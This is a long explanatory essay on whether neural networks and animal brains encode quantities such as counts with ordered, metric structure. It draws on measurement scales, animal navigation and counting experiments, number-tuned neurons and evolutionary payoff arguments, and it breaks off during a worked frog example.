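# Do Trained Neural Networks Encode Task Variables with Ordered, Metric Structure?

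## What it means to preserve order and distance

Brains and artificial neural networks both keep track of quantities. An animal that walks away from its nest needs a record of how far it has gone, and a network that predicts computer code needs a record of how many brackets are still open. A task variable is any quantity or category that matters for doing a task, such as a count, a rank, a date or a position. Its values are usually related to one another. Three comes after two, and five is further from one than two is. Neuroscientists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether the internal states that stand for these values are related in matching ways or are merely different from one another, as names are.

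A small network that counts to five reads a row of one to five identical symbols, then a marker that ends the row, and has to produce the same number of symbols and stop. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks on a larger version of this task, with counts from 1 to 20. No symbol in the training data stood for a number, and the networks only had to predict the next symbol.

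A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which holds one number. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and passes the result through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The list of numbers that the units produce for one input is called an activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Some of the networks that Grant and colleagues trained were recurrent, which means they process one symbol at a time and carry a single activation, the hidden state, from each symbol to the next. Anything a recurrent network retains about the count when the row ends must therefore be in the hidden state.

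The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct symbols. The training program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what the hidden state for "three" should look like. After training, there are five points to examine, one per count (strictly, five small clouds, since other things vary from run to run). The dispute is about how these points are arranged.

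Researchers often begin by fitting a probe, a simple second model that estimates the task variable from an activation. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the products to estimate the count. If the estimates are good on inputs the probe has not seen, then the activation contains the count and a weighted sum can extract it. How the five points are arranged is a separate question, as a worked example below shows.

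### Four kinds of scale

The vocabulary for describing such arrangements is older than neural networks. From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members never agreed, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement comes in several forms. He defined it as assigning numerals to things according to any rule, and he sorted the rules into four kinds of scale by the relations the numerals record.

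On a nominal scale, numerals serve only as names. Stevens's example is the numbering of football players, where a coach could swap any two numbers, or replace them all with letters, and lose no information. An ordinal scale adds greater and less. Minerals ranked by hardness are the classic case. The ranks 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 10, 11, or any other numbers that rise in the same order, because the ranks do not measure how much harder one mineral is than the next. An interval scale adds equality of differences. Celsius, Fahrenheit and calendar dates are interval scales, and an equation of the form x′ = ax + b converts one temperature scale or one calendar into another. The zero is a convention, so a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10. A ratio scale has a true zero and adds equality of ratios. Only multiplication by a constant, as in converting feet to inches,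 preserves it. Length is a ratio scale, and so is counting, the scale "we use when we count such things as eggs, pennies, and apples".

Each kind of scale keeps all the relations of the kinds before it, and richer scales support more valid conclusions. If 4 and 8 are jersey numbers, one can conclude that they belong to different players. If they are hardness ranks, one can also conclude that the second mineral is harder. If they are temperatures, the gap between them equals the gap between 10 and 14, and if they are counts of eggs, the second basket holds twice as many as the first. Stevens also gave a test based on which changes a scale can undergo and still serve its purpose. If the scale still works when one adds a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still works when one squares or cubes the values, it is not even an interval scale, and if it still works when one swaps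 any two values, it is nominal.

The scheme has had critics from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people still used it to design statistical software without answering the old objections. *Mathematization, Not Measurement* describes the scales as "revolutionary but flawed". Much of the dispute is about which statistical tests a researcher may run on which data. The question about networks needs only the ladder of relations, which can be used whichever side of the dispute one takes.

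Stevens's ladder gives three terms for that question. In a nominal encoding, the internal states serve only as labels, so "same" and "different" are the only relations among them that carry information about the values. In an ordinal encoding, some usable relation among the states matches the order of the values. In a metric encoding, the distances between states match the distances between values, up to a stated rescaling. The split between ordinal and metric follows a custom in multidimensional scaling, a family of methods that draw a map of items from the distances between them. *Measurement levels* (2015) notes that people there often call the nominal and ordinal levels non-metric and the interval and ratio levels metric. "Structure-preserving" covers everything above the nominal level, as well as structures outside Stevens's ladder, such as the cycle of the months or an operation like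 addition.

A count has the full set of relations, but how many of them each trained network preserves is an open question.

### Mappings that carry relations over

Mathematicians have exact terms for the properties a mapping can preserve, such as order and distance. Let f map each value to the network's internal state for it, so that f(3) is the activation for "three".

The mapping f from values to states is a homomorphism if, whenever a relation R holds between values a and b, a corresponding relation R′ holds between f(a) and f(b). If R is "smaller than" and R′ is "to the left of", a homomorphism puts the state for 2 to the left of the state for 3. The mapping can also preserve operations. It preserves addition, for example, if some way ∘ of combining two states gives f(a + b) = f(a) ∘ f(b).

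An isomorphism is a homomorphism that pairs the values one-to-one with all the states in the set. The relation also holds among the states only where it holds among the corresponding values.

A map f is an isometry if the distance between f(a) and f(b) equals the distance between a and b for every pair. Activations have no natural unit of length, so in practice the test is whether the distance between f(a) and f(b) equals c|a − b|, with the same constant c for every pair.

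Isomorphism is too strict a requirement for representation. Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, gives the example of a thermometer whose column rises only in one-centimetre steps, from 0 to 100, while the temperature varies continuously from 0 to 100 degrees. There are 101 heights and infinitely many temperatures, so no one-to-one mapping between them can exist, yet the thermometer clearly represents temperature. A homomorphism allows for this, because many temperatures can share one height as long as a higher temperature never gets a lower one. The smallest difference that shows up in the column is the thermometer's resolution. Similarly, a network that merges the states for 19 and 20 has a coarse code at the top of its range, but that code may still be ordered.

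Homomorphism alone, however, is too weak a requirement. In Maley's example, 0 degrees maps to a height of 12 cm, 1 degree to 44 cm and 2 degrees to 5 cm. The heights look scrambled, but we can define a relation on which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, and the mapping preserves order under that relation. The same method works for any network. We can list any five distinct activations, whatever their positions, by the count they represent and treat the order of the list as the relation. The existence of an order-preserving mapping therefore shows only that the states are distinct. The claim is informative only if we choose the relation in advance and the states have it independently of the mapping. For Maley, it is a physical magnitude, such as the height of a column or the firing rate of a neuron, that rises or falls with what it represents. For activations, the usual candidate is distance.

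### Five numbers in three codes

"Distance" can still mean more than one thing. Three ways of coding the values 1 to 5 bring out the differences.

The first code, called one-hot, uses five units and switches on a different one for each value, so 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The second puts the values on a straight line, each a distance of 1 from the next. The last puts them on a circle of radius 1, with each value 30 degrees further round than the one before. The table gives the distance between two values' codes for each difference between the values.

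| Gap between the values | One-hot | Line | Circle, straight across | Circle, along the arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 1.73 | 2.09 |

In the one-hot code, every pair of values is √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the code for 1 is as far from the code for 2 as from the code for 5. Shuffling the five codes among the five values does not change the table, so the code passes Stevens's test for a nominal scale. It keeps the values distinct but does not preserve their order or the relative distances between them.

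The line is an isometry. Differences between values come back as distances, with nothing stretched, and every conclusion about differences that holds for the numbers holds for the points. A line can also keep order and lose distance. Put each value at its logarithm, and the step from 1 to 2 has length 0.69 while the step from 4 to 5 has length 0.22. The order is intact, and equal steps in the count are no longer equal steps in the code. (Steps of equal ratio are equal: from 2 to 4 is again 0.69. A logarithmic line is therefore a metric encoding of proportions, which is why the rescaling needs stating.)

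People misunderstand each other about the circle because distance on it can be measured in two ways. The straight-line distance through the inside of the circle is 2 sin(15° × gap). A larger gap between values always means a larger straight-line distance between their codes, but each step adds less than the one before, so four steps cover only 3.35 times the distance of one. Along the arc, four steps cover exactly four times the distance of one. The curve that activations trace as a variable runs through its values is called a representation manifold, so the arc length is distance along the manifold and the straight-line length is distance through the surrounding space. Anyone who claims that a network "preserves distance" has to specify which of the two they mean.

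With only five values, straight-line distance and distance along the arc at least agree about which values are further apart, but on a longer arc they can disagree. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) trained a network to count from 1 to 10 while a robot arm with a wrist-mounted camera visited objects one after another. Using a method designed to pick out rotations in neural activity, they found that the network's state turned by about 30.6 degrees with each count, and that the angle tracked the number closely (a correlation of 0.97). If those states lay on a perfect circle, the straight-line distance from 1 would grow up to 7 and then shrink. The state for 10 would be 1.35 radii from the state for 1, closer than the state for 4, at 1.44 radii, even though the numbers would still be in order along the arc.

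The part of the network that processes the camera images had its own geometry, which differed between versions of the network. Shangguan and colleagues projected its activations onto a plane. In versions that started from visual layers already trained on photographs and also received signals from the arm, the ten numbers lay roughly along a straight line. In versions that received only the images, the numbers formed a U, with their order partly intact along the curve. The researchers consider the U worse for telling magnitudes apart, because 1 and 10 can end up close together at its tips, and a later stage that compares numbers by simple distance would then confuse them.

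The three codes also show that a linear probe can score perfectly on a code with no order and almost perfectly on a curved one. On the one-hot code, the probe gives the five units the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its output is exactly the count. It would do equally well with the weights 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4 if the researcher asked it to predict the values in that scrambled order, because the order comes from the choice of targets. On the circle, the best linear probe outputs 1.07, 1.88, 3.00, 4.12 and 4.93, which most people would take for a straight line with a little noise. A probe's success shows that a weighted sum can recover the values, but the distances have to be checked separately.

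### Relations that do some work

Five points might also lie in order along a line without anything using that order. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose evidence comes from animals that navigate, keep time and count, excluded such cases in 1989 by defining representation as a "functioning isomorphism" between processes in the brain and an aspect of the environment. "Functioning" means that the match helps the animal adapt its behaviour to that aspect. *Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2017) uses the looser term "functioning homomorphism", a partial sameness of form that the brain exploits in dealing with the world. Maley's thermometer fits this looser definition. Gallistel's example of a merely nominal code, like Stevens's, is the numbers on athletes' jerseys. A player who wears 20 is not twice a player who wears 10, and nobody on the field uses the difference between the numbers.

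The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) draws a similar contrast for signals in *Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication*, using terms adapted from a book by Gallistel and Adam King. His example is Paul Revere, the American revolutionary who waited for a signal from a Boston church, which was to be one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. This sign system is nominal, because the fact that two is more than one corresponds to nothing about land and sea. If the sexton had instead shown a single lantern, and made it brighter for a larger army, the system would have been organized, because "brighter than" among signals would have mapped to "larger than" among armies. A dimmer lantern for a larger army would have worked equally well if Revere had read it that way, so a code that preserves order can run in either direction. Godfrey-Smith wants the relation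 among signs to be "natural", to exclude relations invented after the fact, but he concedes that the word is problematic.

Whether a sign system is organized depends on the receiver as well as the sender. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine animals that give louder alarm calls when a predator is closer, because they are more agitated. If the animals that hear the calls respond only to whether there was a call, the system is nominal, even though loudness varies with the predator's distance. It becomes organized once the hearers respond to loudness. Planer and Godfrey-Smith reserve a stricter term, encoded, for systems in which a precise rule relates signs to the world, such as a call of 110 − N decibels for a threat N metres away. The step from rough organization to such a rule resembles the step from preserving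 order to preserving distance.

In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea divides systems of signs into three kinds, adding a distinction that talk of "structure" tends to blur. Nominal systems include Revere's lanterns and the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have separate calls for eagles, snakes and leopards. A monkey gains nothing from knowing which two calls sound alike. In an organized family, similar signs stand for similar things because a single systematic rule covers them all. In the honeybee's waggle dance, for example, more waggles mean the nectar is further away. Bees that have only ever danced for other distances can signal nectar at 400 metres, and the watching bees will fly roughly the right distance because their response follows the same rule. Small errors do little harm, because a slightly wrong dance sends the bees to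 a slightly wrong place.

Shea reserves the term structural representation for a stronger case, and his standard example is a map, where the distance between two dots itself represents the distance between two towns. Bees don't use the relation between two dances in this way, because each bee follows one dance at a time and never compares them. By this standard, a network that holds one count at a time can have an organized set of states for its counts without having a structural representation, because nothing uses the fact that the state for 3 lies near the state for 4. Maley rejects the distinction between thermometers and maps and treats a map as a thermometer with more dimensions. Both would accept that a row of count states in the right order preserves order. They disagree about whether it is the same kind of representation as a map, but this matters little for most experiments on networks.

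Shea then applies his division to deep networks, arguing that their activations usually form organized families because later layers treat similar activations in similar ways. Suppose one neuron's firing rate is the sum of the rates of two others, and all three rates stand for numbers of objects. The circuit then adds those numbers, which it can do only because higher rates stand for higher numbers throughout. But a network can also turn points in a continuous space into symbols, meaning things whose only relevant property is being the same as or different from one another. This happens if later layers divide the space into regions, do something unrelated in each, and ignore where in a region an activation falls. In a mixed case, the regions might stand for different individuals while their order along one direction gives the individuals' rank, but that direction carries rank only if later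 processing relies on it.

The counting network may or may not use the order and distances of its hidden states. Suppose that its five hidden states lie evenly along a line, and that the later layers only check which of five stretches of the line the state is in and look up a separate response for each. A researcher who measured the distances would find a perfect metric arrangement, but the later layers would be using the states only as labels, without using their order or spacing.

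## The case from animal learning that brains compute with ordered quantities

An animal can tell 3 from 5 using only labels, but labels alone are not enough to add the two numbers or act on the difference between them. Behaviour can therefore reveal something about how a brain encodes a quantity, even without neural recordings. Gallistel has argued since the 1980s that animals routinely do such arithmetic, so their brains must hold distances, counts and durations in a form that other processes can add, subtract and divide. This claim goes well beyond order, since it also gives the encoded values metric and algebraic structure.

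### Adding up a journey

The desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor* forages on open ground in Tunisia. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, describes one ant that headed north-west from its nest for several metres, wandered in tangled loops, and found a dead scorpion. It bit off a piece and ran home by a far more direct route.

To do this without landmarks, the ant needs to keep a running total of its movements, a method navigators call dead reckoning. Suppose it walks 6 metres north, 3 metres west and 2 metres south. It is now 4 metres north and 3 metres west of the nest, so home is 5 metres away, roughly to the south-east. None of the three legs had that length or direction, so the ant can get the answer only by combining them.

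Experimenters tested this by catching ants as they started home and releasing them somewhere else. The ants ran in the direction and about the distance that would have taken them home from where they were caught. The ant in the example, if moved 20 metres east, would run its 5 metres and end up about 20 metres east of the nest. A stored total produces this error, which an ant following a scent trail or the sight of the nest could not make.

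Ants run home correctly even after outward routes that are new to them, which is evidence that their brains use ordered quantities rather than arbitrary labels. A brain could in principle do the same arithmetic with labels, by naming every possible leg and storing a table of the correct homeward run for each combination of names. But outward routes hardly ever repeat, so most of the table would cover routes that no ant has run.

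Honeybees do a similar sum with angles. A returning forager's dance shows the direction of food relative to the sun, and the food's compass direction is the sun's compass direction plus that angle. If the sun is at 120 degrees and the food is 40 degrees clockwise of it, the food lies at 160 degrees. If a beekeeper shuts the hive for several hours after the dance and the sun moves to 180 degrees, a bee must fly 20 degrees anticlockwise of the sun to reach the food. Gallistel cites Karl von Frisch's finding that bees make this correction.

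Bees also need to know where the sun will be, which depends on latitude and season. Dyer and Dickinson raised bees in an incubator and let them see the sun only in the late afternoon. The bees still treated the sun as due east all morning and due west from about noon. Gallistel infers that bees inherit a rough function from time of day to the sun's direction and use experience to adjust it. The structure here is a cycle with addition defined on it.

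Menzel and colleagues tested vector subtraction by tracking bees with radar. The bees had flown repeatedly to one feeding site and knew of another only from watching dances in the hive. When the first site ran out of food, they searched around it for a while and then flew straight to the second, provided the two directions from the hive were close enough. This shortcut, which the bees had never flown, is the difference between the vectors from the hive to the two sites. The result also complicates Shea's view that bees don't use the relation between one dance and another. They seem to use the relation between a danced place and a place they have visited, if Gallistel is right about how they find the shortcut.

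### Counting presses

Mechner introduced a counting test for rats in 1958. A rat had to press one lever at least N times, with N set at 4, 8, 12 or 16, before pressing another lever would bring food. No signal marked when the rat had pressed enough. The rats tended to switch close to N, and the spread of their counts widened as N grew. In a similar test, where the rat had to finish its presses before trying the feeder, N ranged from 4 to 24.

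A rat that presses at a steady rate could pass this test by timing itself. Gallistel's 1989 argument therefore relied on experiments that changed the animals' motivation, which altered how fast they pressed but not how many times. Later descriptions of the original experiment, by Mechner and Guevrekian in 1962, are hard to reconcile. Meck and Church (1983), in *A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes*, report that thirstier rats pressed faster and switched levers after the same number of presses. Light, Cotten and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice*, describe a comparison of two reward schedules and add that it was not a counting task. However, Meck and Church also mention that Laties obtained a similar result in 1972 by using drugs to change the press rate.

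Meck and Church separated number from time more directly. They trained ten rats to press the left lever after two bursts of noise lasting 2 seconds in all, and the right lever after eight bursts lasting 8 seconds. Then they held the duration at 4 seconds and varied the number of bursts, or held the number at four and varied the duration. The rats chose each lever equally often at 4.02 bursts and at 4.07 seconds, and were about equally sensitive to number and duration. Methamphetamine shifted the choice curves for both number and duration by about 10 per cent.

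Meck and Church concluded that rats use one mechanism for both timing and counting. In their model, an internal pacemaker sends pulses through a switch into an accumulator. For timing, the switch stays closed while the interval runs. For counting, each burst closes it for a roughly fixed period of about 200 milliseconds. The level in the accumulator therefore rises with the duration or the number of bursts.

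The rats' midpoint between 2 and 8 was 4, which is twice 2 and half of 8, rather than 5, which is equally far from both by subtraction. The model explains this by assuming that rats compare quantities by their ratio. A brain that stored logarithms and compared them by subtraction would produce the same midpoint, so these choices don't show which method the rats use. In both cases the rats use more than order, because order alone places 3, 4, 5 and 6 between 2 and 8 without making any of them the midpoint.

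Light and colleagues, including Gallistel, reused Mechner's task to test whether animals count or time when they could do either. Four mice had to make at least 10 presses and four at least 20. The test relies on variation in how fast the mice press. Suppose a mouse takes unusually long to make half its usual number of presses. If it is counting, it will finish late because it still has the other half to make, whereas if it is timing, it will stop at the usual time with fewer presses than normal.

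All eight mice finished later after a slow start, as expected if they were counting. But in six of them, a high count halfway through the usual time also went with a high final count, as expected if they were timing. Most of the mice apparently combined estimates of count and time, which Light and colleagues consider rational when both are unreliable. The use of timing hardly weakens Gallistel's case, because elapsed time is also an ordered quantity.

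### Intervals and rates

Animals' timing errors grow roughly in proportion to the interval, a property that Gibbon (1977) named scalar timing in *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing*. Counting shows the same pattern. Light and colleagues cite evidence that pigeons' average number of pecks rose linearly as the required number went from 4 to 32, while the spread stayed a fairly constant fraction of the average.

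Food-storing birds deal with much longer intervals. Western scrub jays make more than 30,000 caches and return to them weeks or months later. In experiments by Clayton, Dickinson and their collaborators, jays preferred fresh worms to peanuts, but went to the peanuts first if the worms had been hidden long enough to rot. Gallistel takes this to mean that a jay subtracts the date of hiding from the present date and compares the result with a remembered rotting time. A memory that fades steadily with age might produce the same behavior without subtraction, if the jay learned how faint a memory is when the worms have rotted. That mechanism needs only an ordered code for age.

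Foraging behaviour suggested to Gallistel that the brain divides a number by a duration. Animals that can feed in two places tend to split their time in proportion to the rate at which each supplies food. If one place has given six pieces in three minutes and the other four pieces in four minutes, the rates are 2 and 1 per minute, so the animal should spend two thirds of its time at the first place. If it went by number alone, it would spend 60 per cent of its time there.

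### Learning as a change in connections

The rival, associative account begins with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the sounds of someone preparing food. On this view, repeatedly pairing the sound with food strengthens a path from the neurons that respond to the sound to those that drive the glands. Learning is a change in connection strengths, and no strength stands for a quantity in the world. The psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner argued that behaviour that looks guided by an inner picture of the world is a chain of stimuli and responses.

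Such a theory can explain much of the evidence. Each lever press leaves a rat in a slightly different state, more tired or further along in a rhythm, and the state that usually goes with food can become the cue for switching levers. Neighbouring states resemble one another, so the rat sometimes switches a little early or late. But this explanation assumes that the states are ordered. When N is eight, the state after seven presses has to resemble the state after eight more closely than the state after two does, or the errors would not cluster near N.

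Matching foraging time to food rates is even easier to explain without arithmetic. Suppose that each piece of food adds 1 to the strength of a place, and that every strength loses a tenth of its value per minute. The strength levels off around 20 at two pieces per minute, where gains balance losses, and around 10 at one piece per minute. An animal that divides its time in proportion to these strengths spends two thirds of it at the richer place. It needs no counter, clock or division to do this, so matching time to rates is weak evidence for arithmetic.

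Dead reckoning is harder to explain this way. Gallistel points out that if an ant's running total of its displacement leaked, as the strengths in the foraging example do, the ant would register that it was getting closer to home while it stood still. Also, no history of reward connects a new outward route with the correct way back.

Gallistel also argues that connection strengths could not store quantities. The strength of an association depends on how many times the sound and food were paired, the delay between them, the loudness of the sound and the tastiness of the food, among other factors. Twenty pairings with a long delay might leave the same strength as five with a short one, so nobody could work out the delay from the strength. Gallistel adds that the receiving neuron cannot separate the strength from the incoming signal, because it receives only their product. A strength of 2 with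 a signal of 3 has the same effect as a strength of 1 with a signal of 6.

These are good arguments against storing a distance in a single connection, but they are much weaker when the quantity is held in the network's activity. In the counting networks that Grant and colleagues trained, the hidden state carries the count and the weights determine how each new symbol changes it, so no part of the network has to read a weight back. Some models of dead reckoning in the brain work in a similar way. Neurons form a ring, ordered by the directions they represent, and a bump of activity marks the animal's heading. When the animal turns, the resulting signals move the bump round the ring. Moving the bump to the next neuron adds a small angle, which works only because neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring directions.

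Gallistel replies that neurons use energy for as long as they fire, so sustained activity cannot preserve large amounts of information for long. That seems right for a jay remembering thousands of caches over a winter, but not for an ant keeping a single total on one trip. He also objects that many such models do arithmetic with look-up tables and need a separate table for each pair of variables they combine. A jay that can fly from any of 30,000 caches to any other could need roughly 900 million different subtractions (Gallistel's own figure is ten billion). Its genes cannot specify a circuit for each, so the same circuit must work on any two positions.

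He proposes instead a memory that the brain can write to and read from like a computer's, and he admits that its physical basis is unknown. The behaviour supports the more modest conclusion that some processes in these animals add and subtract quantities in new combinations. It remains unclear whether the quantities are stored in something like a computer's registers.

### Neurons tuned to numbers

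Recordings show that some neurons respond to quantities. Nieder (2016) reviews research on cardinal number, such as how many runners are in a race, which he distinguishes from ordinal and nominal number. In monkeys, some neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex fire most for one preferred number of items and progressively less for numbers further from it. *Numerosity as a visual property* (2023) also mentions number-selective neurons in crows and newly hatched chicks. Birds are an interesting comparison with primates because, according to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (2020), their endbrain evolved a radically different architecture over 320 million years of parallel evolution.

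In 1989 Gallistel argued that detectors for single numbers would represent number "in name only", because nothing about a neuron that fires for 4 and another that fires for 5 makes 5 larger than 4. This is fair if each neuron responds only to its own number, but he overlooked what happens when the responses overlap.

Suppose five neurons each respond most to a different number from 1 to 5. Each fires at 10 spikes per second for that number, 6 for a number one step away, 2 for a number two steps away, and 0 for any other. The number 1 then produces the rates (10, 6, 2, 0, 0), and 2 produces (6, 10, 6, 2, 0). The table compares the distances between these lists of rates with the distances for five neurons that each fire at 10 for one number and 0 for the rest.

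| Numbers compared | Overlapping neurons | Neurons without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| 1 and 5 | 16.5 | 14.1 |

This is the one-hot code again unless the responses overlap. Overlap makes larger differences in number give larger distances, so someone who did not know which neuron preferred which number could recover the sequence from the distances alone. They could not tell which end was 1, because the distances are the same in both directions. The code is also not metric in straight-line distance. The step from 4 to 5 adds almost nothing to the distance from 1, because the responses to 1 and 4 already have little in common.

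Overlap also affects what a later neuron learns. Suppose it learns to respond to 2 by strengthening each connection in proportion to the firing rates that 2 produces. It will then respond to 3 at 82 per cent of full strength, to 1 at 75, to 4 at 43 and to 5 at only 14. Without overlap, it would respond only to 2. So even simple associative learning uses the order of the numbers, and it produces the errors animals make, which are mostly responses to neighbouring numbers.

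Place cells can encode position in the same way. Each cell fires when the animal is in a particular region, and these regions overlap, so nearby places produce similar patterns of activity across the population. When two places are so far apart that no cell responds in both, the similarity between their patterns no longer depends on distance, so navigating between them requires another mechanism.

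Other neurons look more like the accumulator that Meck and Church proposed. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found parietal neurons whose firing varied in a graded way with the number of items, from 2 to 32, within 100 milliseconds of the items appearing. Over half of the neurons had firing rates that rose or fell steadily with number, according to *Neurons for Numerosity*, a summary of the study. The firing rate of one such neuron preserves the order of the numbers. Roitman and colleagues suggest that these graded neurons may provide input to neurons tuned to particular numbers.

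Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, recorded from single neurons in a visual area of the pigeon brain while the birds matched numbers across a delay. A categorical code in their sense may still be ordered, if the activity for 3 resembles the activity for 4 more than the activity for 6. Pigeons, crows and monkeys behave alike but may not share one code. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, caution that no one knows how far similar behaviour across species reflects similar neural mechanisms.

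Number neurons have overlapping, graded responses, which counters the objection that they merely label numbers. Gallistel also requires that something compute with the code, and this is harder to show. A pigeon matching numbers across a delay only has to judge whether two numbers are the same, and labels are enough for that. Timing experiments get somewhat closer. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments* (2015), rats heard two tones between 0.6 and 2.4 seconds apart and judged whether the gap was longer than 1.5 seconds. The researchers traced these judgments to changing activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The rats were using an ordered quantity, but only to compare it with a boundary, which requires no addition. Gallistel suggests in *Numbers and brains* (2017) that brains may turn out to be "numbers all the way down". The number recordings fit a weaker idea,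 that brains hold ordered codes in which learning about one value carries over to similar values. The best evidence for addition still comes from the ants and bees.

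## Whether natural selection favours encodings that keep the order of the world

If ants add up distances and the neurons for 3 and 4 overlap in a monkey's brain, then natural selection can produce ordered codes. Many perception researchers believe it usually does, because animals that perceive the world accurately should outlive those that don't. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several colleagues reject this reasoning. Their interface theory of perception compares what an animal perceives to a computer desktop, whose icons let people manage files without seeing the circuitry. According to the theory, selection tunes perception to payoff, an animal's gain in survival and reproduction, so perception keeps the order of the world only where payoff follows that order.

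In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Hoffman, Fields and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea with an imaginary creature that eats a substance called stuph and sees only light grey and dark grey. If more stuph is always better, the creature does well to see light grey when there is a lot and dark grey when there is little, and its two shades keep the order of the amounts. But if a medium amount is best, that creature gets mixed results from either shade. A rival that sees light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes can go wherever it sees light grey. The rival eats better, although it sees far too little and far too much as the same shade.

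Many real payoffs peak at an intermediate value. Blood glucose can be too high or too low, and according to Prakash and colleagues, oxygen sustains human life only between 19.5 and 23.5 per cent.

### Counting payoff functions

Prakash and colleagues' Total Orders Theorem concerns how often payoffs preserve order. In it, the world has n states and there are m possible payoff values, with both sets ranked from lowest to highest. A payoff function assigns one value to each state. Prakash and colleagues count only "admissible" functions, those that give the highest value to at least one state, reasoning that selection can do little if no state has a high payoff. There are mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ admissible functions, which is the number of all possible functions minus the number that never use the highest value.

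A payoff function keeps the order of the states if the payoff never falls as the state rises, with ties allowed. The theorem's count of ordered functions also includes those that reverse the order. The two kinds together number 2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A function that never falls must give the last state the highest value, and there are C(n + m − 2, m − 1) ways to give the other n − 1 states values that never fall, chosen from the m available. The functions that never rise are mirror images of these. By the theorem, the ordered share of admissible functions goes to zero as n grows, whether m stays fixed or grows at the same rate.

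| States and payoff values | Ordered, among all admissible functions | Ordered, if the payoff changes by at most one step between neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 140 of 2,101 (6.7%) | 32 of 81 (40%) |
| 10 and 10 | 97,240 of 6,513,215,599 (0.0015%) | 1,024 of 19,683 (5.2%) |

(The formula and the table count the flat function, which gives every state the highest value, as both rising and falling.) A simpler count of all functions that never fall, admissible or not, gives 126 of 3,125 for five states and 92,378 of 10 billion for ten, so the exact definition makes little difference to the result.

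Prakash and colleagues prove similar theorems for other structures. For cycles, the number of payoff functions that preserve addition round the cycle is the greatest common divisor of the number of states and the number of payoff values. With twelve months and twelve payoff values, 12 of about 5.8 trillion functions preserve it. The paper leaves distances for later work.

These calculations treat every admissible payoff function as equally likely, so the payoff at 20 degrees carries almost no information about the payoff at 21. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the standard unbiased choice. They argue that anyone who prefers another must show that the logic of natural selection requires it, and they doubt that anyone can. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) offer a reason to prefer another in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*.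 If payoffs varied at random along some dimension of the world, an animal would gain nothing by perceiving it. The dimensions that animals do perceive should therefore be ones along which similar states have similar payoffs. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, cites the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's judgement that nobody has good grounds to assume payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world.

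The last column of the table shows how much smoothness matters. If the payoff can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay level between neighbouring states, there are 3ⁿ⁻¹ admissible functions when n and m are equal, and 2ⁿ of them count as ordered. For ten states, the ordered share rises from about one in 67,000 to one in 19. It still shrinks towards zero as n grows, because a smooth payoff has more chances to change direction. Smoothness therefore answers the claim that ordered payoffs are extremely rare, but it doesn't rule out payoffs that rise and then fall, as the one for oxygen does.

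### One code for several payoffs

A better reply starts from the fact, which Prakash and colleagues themselves emphasise, that payoffs depend on the animal, its condition and what it is doing as well as on the object. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala, offer nothing to a full one looking for a mate, and poison a person. The theorem applies only once the animal, condition and activity are fixed, but a koala uses the same eyes whether it is hungry or full. Hoffman and Manish Singh asked in 2012 whether a code that serves many payoffs would come closer to the truth. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open until someone built detailed models.

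Berke and colleagues imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds its best food, fly larvae, in fresh water. The table gives illustrative numbers for their example, with nine equally common salt levels.

| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff for food | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

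The frog needs only five labels to predict the egg payoff perfectly. One covers levels 1 and 9, another covers 2 and 8, and so on up to a label for level 5 alone. But with these labels, the frog can predict the food payoff no better than a frog that cannot taste salt, because every label gives the same best guess. The label for 1 and 9 means a payoff of 9 or 1, which averages 5, and the label for 2 and 8 means 8 or 2, which also averages 5.

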